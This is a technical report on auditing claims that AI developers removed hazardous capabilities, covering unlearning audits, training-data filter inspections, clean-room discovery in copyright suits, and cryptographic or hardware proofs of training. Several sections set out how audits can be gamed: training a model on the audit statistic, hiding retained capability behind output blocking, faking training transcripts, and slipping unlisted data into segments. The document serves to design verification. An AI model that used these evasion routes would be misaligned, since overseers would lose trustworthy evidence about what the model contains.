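One study separates the information about the deleted texts into an erased part, found only in the original model, and a residual part, found in both the original and the unlearned model. Across the major unlearning methods tested, a simple classifier could still pick out the deleted texts from the unlearned model's activity. Models with more residual information were more vulnerable to known attacks that try to reconstruct the deleted text. The estimate of the residual part is a lower bound, so a high value is good evidence of incomplete unlearning, but a low value does not show that unlearning was complete. The tests used invented author profiles, news articles and Harry Potter material, and the method has not yet been shown to detect a leftover skill.

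Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, also compare the two checkpoints, but leave the comparison to the developer. They want a company to be able to show a user that it has honoured a deletion request. For each text, the company calculates

G = average over the tokens of [log p_before(token) − log p_after(token)]

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to each token of the correct answer. G is large when the original model expected the answer and the unlearned one does not. If G is reliably higher for the deleted texts than for the retained ones, the company has its evidence. The score is again an AUC, and here 1 is the best result, because it means that G separates the two groups perfectly.

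Some unlearning methods do badly on this score. Tiwary and colleagues fix that with a further round of training, called GapWiden, that raises G directly to 6 on the deleted texts and holds it near zero on the retained ones. At G = 6, the unlearned model on average finds each token about 400 times less likely than the original did. With Llama 8B and the largest set of deletions, one method's audit score rose from 0.623 to a perfect 1.000, but the company had trained the model on the same statistic that it then presented as evidence.

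The company can also choose among several statistics. Tiwary and colleagues calculate G and three alternatives, and report whichever gives each method the highest score. One method scored 1.0 on three of the four statistics and 0.0 on the other, where the order of the two groups was reversed.

The last stage, GapVeil, undermines the evidence further. Training the gap into the model makes its answers about deleted topics look odd, so an outsider could guess what the company had deleted. To hide this, the company has the original model draft every answer and uses the unlearned model only to help calculate G for each draft. If G is too high, the system discards the draft and tries again, up to three times, with the rejected draft's words suppressed. If every draft fails, the user gets the one with the lowest G.

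This is called output blocking. The original model still writes the answers on the company's servers and retains everything it learned, so anyone who got past the check or stole the weights would have the whole capability.

The check also lets some deleted facts through. In one published example, the original model answers that an invented author's books are key resources in academic courses. After both stages, the system answers that her works are widely used as textbook materials, which is nearly the same fact. Tiwary and colleagues measure forgetting by whether the content words of the correct answer reappear, so a paraphrase like this can count as forgetting.

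Tiwary and colleagues designed their system for privacy requests and assume that the company is honest and keeps its weights secret. They acknowledge that even retraining from scratch cannot prove deletion to an outsider. A developer claiming to have removed hazardous capabilities has a reason to want a good score, so the evaluator should choose the statistic after the developer has finalized the weights, and calculate it independently. The evaluator also has to confirm that the model under test is the one that produces the answers customers see. A recovery test is a good second check.

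### The danger of sharing a pre-removal checkpoint

The pre-removal checkpoint is the best reference for checking an unlearning claim, but it is also the dangerous model that the developer was trying not to release. Anyone who copies it gets the full capability without having to attack the unlearned version. A full-size twin trained on unfiltered data would be just as dangerous. Small twins are much safer to hand over, but only because they are less capable.

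Comparing the two versions can also expose what the developer removed. Gulati and Wunder measured how well an auditor with both checkpoints could identify the deleted records among all those used in fine-tuning. Simply calculating how much worse the model predicted each record after the deletion gave an AUC above 0.99, even though the later checkpoint came from exact retraining, which removes the records' influence completely. Deleted records are rare in practice, so a larger share of the flagged records would be false alarms. If about one record in a hundred had been deleted, Gulati and Wunder project that between 37% and 79% of the records flagged by the two best methods would be ones that had been deleted.

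Someone with access to both versions could feed them a large collection of biology papers and see which ones the newer version predicts less well than the older one. Those papers would be a rough copy of the forget set, a list of what the developer's experts consider most dangerous. This would require only the probabilities that each version gives to a text, not the weights. Tiwary and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers reconstructed deleted text by querying a model before and after unlearning. They warn that their own method increases this risk because it deliberately builds a large gap into the weights, and that using it on open-weight models would carry severe privacy risks.

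An evaluator can get most of the value of the checkpoint without receiving a copy. Both versions can answer the evaluator's questions in a secure enclave, or on the developer's own computers in a clean room. Only the two total scores need to leave, since results for individual questions would show where the versions differ. A recovery test can run in the same place.

The developer also has to keep the checkpoint from before the unlearning, which it may prefer to delete for security. Deleting it is reasonable, but destroys the best evidence that the unlearning did anything. A developer that keeps the checkpoint should publish a cryptographic commitment to the file at the time of removal. Otherwise, it could later substitute a copy trained on extra hazardous material, which would make the drop in hazardous capability look larger than it was. The commitment fixes which file the developer must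 produce, but only evidence about the training history can show that the released model came from that file.

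## Inspecting the training data and the filter

Testing a model cannot show that its developer filtered the training data. To find out whether a filter ran and how well it worked, an inspector has to examine the filter, the data and the records of what the filter removed, almost none of which developers publish.

### What to ask for

| Request | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The written definition of hazardous material | Whether the filter covers the subject named in the public claim |
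| The filter's code, models and lists of terms | How the filter decides, and what it cannot recognise |
| The cut-off score, and how the developer chose it | How much hazardous material the developer accepted in order to keep ordinary science |
| Error rates on labelled examples | How often the filter misses hazardous documents or drops harmless ones |
| A log of removals by source, date and filter version | Whether the developer ran the filter on all its data |
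| Random samples of kept and removed documents | Whether the filter did in practice what the developer describes |
| The same for fine-tuning data, synthetic data and licensed sources | Whether hazardous material came in by a route that bypassed the filter |

A filter's description can suggest where an inspector should look for mistakes, even before they open any data. The filter in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, has a blocklist of about 6,000 terms that seldom appear outside discussions of the hazardous subject. Only documents with at least two of these terms go on to a classifier, which the researchers trained on expert-labelled biology papers and on artificial texts written by a language model. The classifier will therefore never see a document that explains a dangerous method in everyday words or in a language the list does not cover. The inspector should check the blocklist closely,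 including its age, since a list from 2024 will lack the names of techniques published in 2026.

Error rates are easy to misread because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose 100,000 documents in a corpus of 10 billion are hazardous, and the filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. The filter then leaves 5,000 hazardous documents in the training data. It also removes about 10 million harmless documents, which are more than 99% of the total removed. An inspector who sampled the removed documents at random would see almost only ordinary science and might wrongly conclude that the filter didn't work.

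A removal claim depends more on how much of the hazardous material the filter catches, and estimates of that share depend on the labelled examples used to test it. If the filter catches all of 300 hazardous examples that it has not seen before, the inspector can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of documents like those. But real web pages may be quite different from the test examples. Chen and colleagues suspected this of the artificial documents they had used to grade Anthropic's classifiers.

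The last row of the table is easy to forget because developers usually describe filtering as something they do to web text before pretraining. Hazardous material can also come in through fine-tuning examples, licensed scientific journals, or synthetic data, which is text written by another model. If that model learned from unfiltered data, the textbooks and worked answers it writes can include the hazardous material that the filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered the more specialised text used in the final training stage, which made up 9% of the training data and was the part richest in technical material.

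If the developer used unlearning, the inspector should ask for the forget set and the retain set. If the developer instead left out some of the training, the inspector needs the full list of post-training tasks.

### Clean rooms

A clean room is a controlled place or computer where an inspector may examine confidential material but not take it away. The best public record of clean rooms being used for AI training data comes from US copyright lawsuits, in which authors and news organisations wanted to know which of their works AI developers had used. Each side in these lawsuits has to let the other examine relevant evidence before trial.

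In 2024, a group of authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates agreed with OpenAI on terms for inspecting its training data. Their representatives would work in a secure room at the company's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet connection. Futurism reported that OpenAI had never let an outside party see this data before. A federal magistrate judge then adopted the terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

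*Stipulation and Order Re* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, has more detailed terms covering data that Microsoft used to post-train OpenAI models. It comes from the suits that The New York Times and others brought against Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Question | Terms of the order |
|---|---|
| Who may enter | People with clearance for "attorneys' eyes only" material. Microsoft must have their names five business days before their first visit. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and a daily log, and show government photo identification |
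| On which machine | A secured laptop in a locked room, with tools for viewing and searching the data |
| Extra software | On seven days' notice, at the inspectors' expense, if Microsoft approves it |
| When | 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. on business days, though automated searches may run day and night by arrangement |
| Notes | On a separate computer, unencrypted and without any copied training data. Inspectors may write down numbers of hits, file sizes and match scores |
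| Copies | Limited extracts on request. Microsoft has seven business days to supply them or object |
| Supervision | Microsoft may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying |

Anthropic negotiated similar terms with a group of authors. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025) also requires a directory of the training data with a short description of its layout, and requires standard data-analysis software to be installed on the computer from the start. It covers source code as well as data, and a safety inspector would need the source code to examine the filter.

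The rules on notes would suit a removal inspection because they let the inspector write down counts and categories, which are mostly what the inspector needs. The rules on copies would suit it less well, because the developer learns from each request for an extract which documents interested the inspector, and can object to handing them over. A safety inspector could ask for extracts to go to a neutral expert instead. Microsoft and the plaintiffs also disagreed about what counted as training data. Microsoft said it had taken part only in post-training, so its room held only data from that stage, and the plaintiffs reserved the right to challenge this. Even when the scope is clear, an inspector learns only about the files in the room and needs separate evidence that the released model was trained on them.

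The New York Times and several other news organisations, which file jointly as News Plaintiffs, had a hard time inspecting OpenAI's training data. They first asked for information about it in February 2024. OpenAI says that it made the data available in early June, but the two sides did not agree on a protocol until October 4. In a joint letter with OpenAI a month later, News Plaintiffs reported losing many hours of access to nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress. By then, their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on the inspection. They had found millions of their works in the data but did not know how many more it contained.

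In the same letter, OpenAI said the plaintiffs' consultants had caused the disruptions by overwhelming the file system with malformed searches, and that the disruptions stopped once the consultants managed the computer's resources better. The data came to several hundred terabytes of unstructured text, and OpenAI had built a system for searching it and installed hundreds of tools. It also said the plaintiffs had made hundreds of irrelevant requests, some for software that did not exist.

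Later that month, the plaintiffs lost much of their work. *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (eDiscovery Today, 2024) describes a letter in which their lawyers said that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since November 1. According to the letter, OpenAI engineers erased all the search data on one of the two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) OpenAI had provided on November 14. The two sides then argued over whether OpenAI had deleted the data or reformatted it, according to *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (Mealey's, 2024).

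The news organisations spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself, and by then about a year had passed since their first request. Developers now release new models every few months, so a safety institute that wants an answer before a release would need the room, the software and the terms ready in advance.

In July 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI. The company had told the court in September 2024 that it lacked tools to search the training datasets efficiently. The plaintiffs allege that this was untrue and that OpenAI had searched for their content before the first of them sued. They say they learned this only in April 2026, when a company witness testified again on the judge's orders. OpenAI denies misrepresenting its ability to search, according to Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

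A safety inspector should ask the developer at the start, in writing, which tools its staff use to search and sort the training data, and ask to use them too. A developer that claims to have filtered its data must have at least one such tool, the filter itself.

The news organisations also had an easier search than a safety inspector would have, because they had the full text of their articles and could look for copies. A safety inspector has to find a type of content however it is worded, and cannot safely load a collection of the most dangerous known documents onto the developer's computer for comparison.

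### Query access

With query access, an inspector can search or count within a dataset without receiving a copy of it. Tools for this exist for open corpora, the collections of training text that anyone may download. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released one such tool, infini-gram, in 2024. It can count how often a phrase of any length occurs in trillions of tokens.

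The program counts how often a phrase occurs with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list. To find the first one, the program checks whether it comes before or after the middle of the list, discards the other half, and repeats. About 40 halvings are enough for a trillion positions. The program then finds the last occurrence the same way and calculates the count from the two places in the list. Without this index, a program that reads a gigabyte per second would need about three and a half days to go through 300 terabytes once.

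OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in 2025, uses the same kind of index to check answers from the institute's OLMo models for passages that appear word for word in the training data. It then shows the documents those passages come from. An inspector could use a similar tool to search for text the model produces instead of guessing which phrases to look for. If the model gives a hazardous answer and long passages of it match documents in the supposedly filtered data, the filter missed those documents.

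If an exact search finds nothing, the inspector learns much less, because the search can miss relevant documents. A search for "myocardial infarction" will not find a page that says "heart attack", a page that discusses the subject only in Spanish, or a scanned textbook stored as images, though a model that learns from pictures may still have been trained on it. Even a stray hyphen or line break can hide a match. Searching by meaning would catch more. A model converts each document into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content end up close together, and the program returns the nearest ones. But it always returns something, so the inspector cannot get a count of zero and has to decide where the relevant results stop.

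Keyword matches can also mislead, because the name of a nerve agent appears in news reports, treaties and safety regulations. The inspector needs to read some of the surrounding text before treating a count of matches as evidence that the filter failed.

Query access can also leak secrets in both directions. The developer sees every search term unless somebody else operates the tool, and a list of terms from an expert in biological weapons is itself an information hazard. An inspector with unlimited searches could slowly copy the data by starting with a known phrase and repeatedly testing which word comes next. Developers could prevent this by limiting the number of searches. Hiding low match counts would also work, but it would hide the rare documents that the inspector is looking for.

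### Code that a third party runs

If the developer will not give an inspector access to the data, the inspector can write a program and have a third party that both sides trust run it. The third party checks that the program cannot copy documents out, runs it on the full dataset at the developer's premises, and releases only the results both sides agreed on, such as the number of documents in each source that score above a certain level. A secure enclave could do much of this work, as it does for secret tests.

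The inspector can then apply an independent classifier to every document instead of a sample. This need not take much computing. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering more than 400 million documents added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, because ordinary processors can check a blocklist quickly and only the flagged documents go to the classifier. The share should be smaller for a larger model, since the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the model's size.

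In June 2025, OpenAI suggested something similar for its chat logs, to check whether conversations that users had deleted differed from the ones it normally keeps, but it wanted to run the searches itself. Under its *[Proposed] Order Re* (2025), OpenAI would draw two random samples of 5 million records each, one from all conversations and one that left out deleted and temporary ones. It would search both for the news organisations' names and web domains and for the word "paywall", then hand over only two tables of hit counts.

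A removal inspection could use the same design to compare the corpus before and after filtering. If hazardous terms appeared 40 times per million documents before the filter and once per million after it, the filter removed about 97% of those documents. The inspector would have to choose terms that are not on the developer's blocklist, because the filter will always score well on terms it was built to block. A third party should run the search, since the developer has an interest in the result.

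| | Clean room | Query access | Third party runs the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector sees | Whole documents | Counts and short extracts | Only the agreed results |
| What the developer learns | Which extracts the inspector wants to keep | Every search term, unless somebody else operates the tool | Only the results, if the third party keeps the program secret |
| What it does best | Judging whether the filter's definition fits real documents | Finding known texts and names | Scoring every document |
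| Where it fails | The inspector can read only a tiny share of the data | Paraphrases, translations and images | Surprises that the program was not written to report |

Inspectors who write code for data they have never seen will make mistakes, as the trouble over malformed searches suggests, so they need realistic dummy data to practise on. They will also want to read what the program flags. It is probably best for the third party to scan all the data and then let the inspectors read the highest-scoring documents in a clean room.

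### How much a sample can show

An inspector who wants to judge the data by reading it has to work from a sample. The inspector should choose the random numbers, because a sample that the developer chose proves little. Suppose that the inspector draws 1 million documents at random from a filtered corpus of 10 billion and finds nothing hazardous. As with a run of failed attempts at a test, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of draws:

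3 / 1,000,000 × 10,000,000,000 = 30,000

So about 30,000 hazardous documents could still be in the corpus, more than the 24,453 papers in WMDP's forget set for biology, which O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain their filtered models. If the filter had missed all of those papers, a sample of a million documents would still contain none of them about 9% of the time.

| Random documents checked, none hazardous | Hazardous documents that could remain in 10 billion |
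|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 30,000 |
| 30 million | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 100 |

Finding a single hazardous document in the sample of a million would raise the bound from 30,000 to about 47,000. The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every hazardous document. One person would need about eight years of full-time work to read a million documents at one minute each, so a classifier has to do the first reading. If it recognises only 80% of hazardous documents, the bound when none are found rises from 30,000 to 37,500.

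In another copyright case, music publishers and Anthropic disagreed about how many records of conversations with Claude to sample. According to the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025), both sides assumed that 0.006% of the records would be of interest. The publishers wanted 24.5 million records, enough to measure the rate to within 5% of its value, and Anthropic offered 1 million. The margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of hits. A million records would contain about 60 hits, giving a margin of 25%, while the 5 million that the court chose would contain about 300, giving a margin of 11%. A safety inspector could accept a 25% margin but would hope for a far lower rate, since 0.006% of 10 billion documents is 600,000.

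In the same case, the magistrate judge barred Anthropic from arguing later that its sample did not represent the full set of records (Van Keulen, 2025). A safety inspector should get the developer to accept the same condition before drawing the sample, so that the developer cannot blame a bad result on an unrepresentative draw.

The inspector can find mistakes much faster by sampling near the filter's cut-off. A typical filter gives each document a score and drops those above, say, 0.5. Suppose 20 million of the kept documents scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and 4,000 of these are hazardous. A random sample of 200,000 from this band would contain about 40 hazardous documents. A sample of the same size from the whole corpus would include only about 400 documents from the band, and probably none of the hazardous ones. Sampling just above the cut-off also shows how much ordinary science the filter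 discards.

Sampling near the cut-off finds documents that the filter almost caught. It misses hazardous documents that the filter wrongly scored low, such as a page in Korean or a paper full of unfamiliar jargon. The inspector therefore also needs a random sample of everything else, and preferably a second classifier, built independently. Suppose that, in a test portion of the unfiltered data, the developer's filter finds 900 truly hazardous documents and the inspector's finds 600, with 540 on both lists. The developer's filter caught 540 of the inspector's 600, or 90%, so its 900 are probably about 90% of the total, which suggests a total of 1,000. Together the two found 960, so both missed about 40. The true number missed is probably higher, because two classifiers tend to miss the same documents.

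### Secrets, personal data and the removed pile

Developers have commercial reasons to refuse these inspections. According to *Deep Ignorance*, private companies avoid revealing how they prepare their data because of competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. In one of the lawsuits that authors have brought against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to hand over a complete dataset called English Colang. OpenAI had offered a compromise limited to 20,000 words and argued that full disclosure would put the data on a less secure system. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce* (2025), the court let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications out of the public record and ordered the parties to file an updated security protocol.

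If a developer keeps the size of its training corpus secret, an inspector can still publish a rate, such as "fewer than 3 hazardous documents per million." The public cannot tell whether this means 300 documents or 30,000, so the inspector should give the regulator the full figure in confidence.

Copyright is a harder problem, because an inspector looking for virology might come across pirated books. The developer will worry that the inspector's notes could become evidence in a lawsuit. Inspectors can promise to record only safety findings, but a court might still demand the notes.

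Web data also contains names, addresses and medical details. Redacting them automatically can ruin the evidence. When a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, the company used an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions, which the judge put at over a thousand per conversation. She called the result "unusable", according to News Plaintiffs. A tool that blanks out names and numbers in a scientific paper might also remove the strains, temperatures and quantities that an expert needs to judge whether the paper is dangerous. Showing the inspector unredacted documents in a clean room, under a duty of confidentiality, would be better.

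The documents the filter removed are the most dangerous material an inspector will ask for. Most of them may be harmless, but anyone who sorted them by the filter's score would have the developer's best guess at the most hazardous documents on the internet. The filter is almost as sensitive, since someone could run it on a fresh copy of the web and rebuild the collection. *Deep Ignorance* could describe its method fairly openly because it filtered out proxies for dangerous knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. A company that filters for the real hazard should keep the removed documents and the filter offline. Inspectors with security clearance could read a random sample in a clean room, while everyone else receives only counts by source and score.

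Even the log of removed documents can be a hazard, because a list of web addresses would lead readers straight to the documents, many of which are still online. Cryptographic fingerprints can also reveal them, since anyone with a public copy of the web could compute the fingerprint of every page and see which ones match. The developer can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each fingerprint and giving the key only to the inspector.

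A developer that wants to delete the removed data for security after training should wait until the inspection is finished, because nobody can judge from fingerprints alone what a filter removed. If the developer has already deleted the removed data but still has the original dataset, the inspector can rerun the filter and check that the new fingerprints match the log.

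## Proving that the inspected data produced the released model

Finding no hazardous material in a corpus is weak evidence about the released model unless the developer can also show that it trained the model on that corpus alone. The developer may have used an older copy of the data, the unfiltered original, or the clean corpus plus a folder of journal articles that the inspector never saw.

The developer has to show that the filter produced the training set from the raw data, that the training run produced the weights from that training set, and that customers are now using those weights. If the developer cheats at any of these steps, inspecting the data no longer shows what the released model was trained on.

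### Fixing the files in advance

The developer first commits to its files, so that it cannot later swap in more convenient ones. It could publish a single fingerprint of the whole training set, but then it would have to reveal the whole set before anyone could check a part of it. Cryptographers avoid this with a tree of fingerprints, known as a Merkle tree. Suppose the training set consists of four files, A, B, C and D:

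1. The developer adds a long random number to each file and computes its fingerprint. This gives a, b, c and d.
2. It joins a to b and fingerprints the pair, which gives ab. It does the same with c and d to get cd.
3. It joins ab to cd and fingerprints that pair. The result is the root, which the developer publishes.
4. Months later, an inspector picks file C. The developer hands over C and its random number, along with d and ab.
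5. The inspector computes c from the file, cd from c and d, and the root from ab and cd.

If the result matches the published root, C is the file that the developer committed to, and the inspector has not seen the contents of A, B or D. If the developer had changed one letter of C, the roots would differ. To check one document out of 10 billion, the inspector needs only 34 other fingerprints, about a kilobyte in all.

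| What the developer commits to | When | What an inspector can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, filter and cut-off | Before filtering | That the filter turns this data into the committed training set |
| Training set | Before training | That the files in the clean room are the committed ones |
| Training code, settings and random seed | Before training | That a re-run follows the original recipe |
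| Checkpoints | During training | That training on the listed data leads from one checkpoint to the next |
| Final weights | Before outside tests | That the tested file is the released one |

The inspector should pick files only after the developer has published the root. The filtering step is then fairly easy to check, because the inspector can rerun the filter on the raw data and compare the output with the committed training set. Rounding differences between chips may change the filter's decision on a few borderline documents, so the inspector should compare the lists of documents as well as the roots.

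The training step is much harder to check. A commitment prevents the developer from changing its account of the training later, but that account may be false, because the developer could commit to a clean training set and then train on a different one.

### Re-running parts of the training

An inspector could repeat the entire training run, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. The second run would also not produce exactly the same weights, because of small differences in how chips round numbers.

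*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes re-running only selected segments. The idea builds on proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, made up of the settings, the order of the data and a series of checkpoints. The verifier picks a checkpoint, trains it on the data listed for the next segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the transcript:

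error = ‖W′ − W‖ / ½(‖W′ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

Here W₀ is the starting checkpoint, W the next checkpoint according to the developer, W′ the verifier's own result, and ‖ ‖ the distance between two sets of weights. The error is 0 for a perfect match, but the verifier has to accept slightly larger values because of rounding.

Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who has only the final weights would find it hard to invent a plausible training history. But a developer making a false removal claim has the real history, plenty of computing power and a reason to edit the transcript. Later researchers also found that an attacker can fake a transcript by choosing supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or by crafting training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction.

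Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call proof of training data. A developer should be unable to pass off one dataset as another, even with a great deal of computing. To block both of these attacks, they calculate the random seed from the dataset itself:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

where H is the fingerprint function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and r is a short number that lets the developer run several experiments. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer changes one document, it gets a different starting point and a completely different order, so it cannot arrange the data to suit a result it already has.

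Their second defence relies on the fact that a model briefly memorizes the text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measured how much better a model predicted each training text than unseen text. The advantage was largest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on the text, and then faded. Invented checkpoints do not show this pattern. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the data, which takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Choi and colleagues tested their defences on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and found the same memorization pattern in public models of up to 1 billion parameters.

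The memory test cannot detect documents that the developer never listed, and leaving documents off the list is the kind of cheating that matters most for a removal claim. Choi and colleagues secretly added extra text to one of the 18 segments of a training run, and the memory test missed it, even when they added GitHub code equal to 5% of the segment. The additions made the weights move unusually far between two checkpoints, and re-running the segment exposed them. But Choi and colleagues say that they would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

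A collection of hazardous papers could be that small. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain their filtered models come to about 150 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. If a developer saved 18 checkpoints during such a run and hid the papers in one segment, the papers would make up about 0.5% of that segment, a tenth of the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested. Saving ten times as many checkpoints would raise the share to 5% but take ten times the storage.

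The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data during the run and the developer cannot fingerprint that data in advance. Developers do much of their cyber training this way, so the method is poorly suited to checking a claim that such training was left out. The verifier also needs the data, the weights and hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest that both sides could use an isolated computer cluster that they trust, so that the verifier holds only fingerprints outside it.

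### Recording every step

In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the developer's own computers do most of the checking while the model trains. At each step, software records fingerprints of the data used and of the weights before and after. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so nobody can remove a step undetected. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change in the weights.

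Fingerprinting billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the software multiplies them by a fixed set of vectors and fingerprints the much shorter result. A developer could look for changes that leave this result the same, but Liu and Sharma prove that such changes must alter many weights at once, which makes the repeated steps more likely to catch them. They also trained a model to evade detection, but the fingerprint exposed every attempt they report.

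For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The finished record ties the final weights to the recorded steps and shows whether a particular text was in the training data. Someone who has the weights but not the training data can check that a given text was absent. A safety inspector could use this to look for known hazardous papers, but would miss translated or reworded copies because their fingerprints would be different.

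The 1% check is more likely to catch a developer who has to falsify more steps. If k steps are false, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^k. With batches of about 490,000 tokens, as Choi and colleagues used, 150 million tokens of hazardous papers would fill about 310 steps, and the check would catch the developer about 96% of the time. With batches of 5 million tokens, the papers would fill only 30 steps, and the chance would fall to about 26%. Checking 10% of the steps would bring it back to about 96%, but would take more computation.

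The main weakness is that the signing program runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer cannot copy, change or imitate it. That may well be true of a university laboratory, but a large AI company with expert engineers and a strong commercial motive would be much harder to stop. Their design also allows a cryptographic proof in place of the scrambled program, but this is slower.

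### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince anyone that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. The developer commits to its data and weights, rewrites each training step as a very large set of equations, and answers random challenges about those equations. If any equation is false, the developer will almost certainly give a wrong answer. Faking a proof would require breaking its cryptography, so outsiders do not need to trust the developer's software or a chip maker.

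These proofs take a very long time to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. That figure is for a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. At the same ratio, a proof for the training run of gpt-oss-120b would take about 2.1 billion chip-hours. The actual time would probably be longer, because full training changes every weight at every step.

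Proofs of full training exist only for much smaller models. The Kaizen system takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps that Choi and colleagues used to train GPT-2 would take about 184 days, and this estimate doesn't account for GPT-2 being twelve times as large.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by instead proving how the model scores on test texts. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts a text. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks the texts, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them. Proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though these totals add up separately timed operations on artificial data and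 do not time a complete proof. The auditor can check the result in under half a second.

The system proves only the finished model's scores, not which data produced the model, although Liang and colleagues present it as a proof of training. A developer making an unlearning claim could use it to prove the scores of both the pre-removal checkpoint and the released model without revealing either. The developer must commit to the weights before seeing the test, so it can't tune them to the test. It sees the test texts afterwards, so an evaluator would have to hand over hazardous questions and could not safely reuse them. The proof also runs on a lower-precision copy of the weights, which may perform slightly differently.

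### Hardware that signs for the training

An enclave can prove which code it ran on a test, and in principle it can do the same for training. A safeguard called secure boot ensures that the chip starts up only with approved software. The chip then takes fingerprints of the training program, the data and the starting checkpoint, runs the training, and signs a statement that these inputs produced a particular new checkpoint. A chain of such statements could connect the first weights to the last. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates of this kind for AI workloads and discusses possible attacks on them.

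Attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but outsiders have to trust the chip maker, as with secret tests. A developer that uses its own chips would therefore be vouching for itself. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also sign false statements, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced government. They consider it promising to pair each AI chip with a secure processor that could save snapshots of the chip's memory, and to enclose both in a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

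| Method | Who can check it | Largest model shown | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript with re-run segments (Choi and colleagues) | A verifier with the data, the weights and similar hardware | 1 billion parameters for the memory test | About 1.3% of the training computing, plus any re-runs |
| Signed record of every step (Liu and Sharma) | Anyone with the record and the starting weights who trusts the signing program | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
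| Zero-knowledge proof of each step (Xia and colleagues) | Anyone | 13 billion parameters, with only a small add-on trained | About 1,000 times the step itself |
| Hardware attestation | Anyone who trusts the chip maker | The enclave pilots ran finished models, not training | Below 5% on an H100, according to Nvidia |

Every method in the table covers only the training that the developer declares. If the developer trained the model on a clean corpus with full attestation, then privately fine-tuned it on hazardous papers, the fingerprint of the released weights would no longer match the end of the chain, and anyone who compared the two would catch the developer. Scher and Thiergart also suggest accounting for all of a data centre's computing, to show that there are not enough spare chip-hours for a forbidden training run. That could expose a secret pretraining run, but it would not expose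 a short fine-tuning run, since outsiders restored some of Evo 2's virus ability in less than an hour on one chip.

### Why weights alone cannot show unlearning

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that training with a set of data and training without it can produce the same weights. A developer therefore cannot prove that it unlearned the data by showing that its model is close to one that never saw the data.

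Models learn from batches of examples, and each step uses only the average effect of the batch:

new weights = old weights − η × (1/b) × (sum of the b examples' gradients)

Here b is the number of examples in the batch, η sets the size of the step, and an example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the weights. Two batches with no example in common can have almost the same average gradient. This becomes more likely as the batches get larger, because differences between individual examples cancel out. Thudi and colleagues show that the chance of a batch's update differing from the typical update by more than ε is at most σ²/(bε²), where σ² measures how much single examples vary. Doubling the batch size therefore halves this upper limit.

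They tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For training steps whose batches included a chosen image, they tried random replacement batches without it and kept whichever gave the closest result. With batches of 1,000 images, the replacement steps differed from the originals by about one part in a million, in the paper's measure of distance between weights. Even when they drew the replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the difference stayed below one part in ten thousand.

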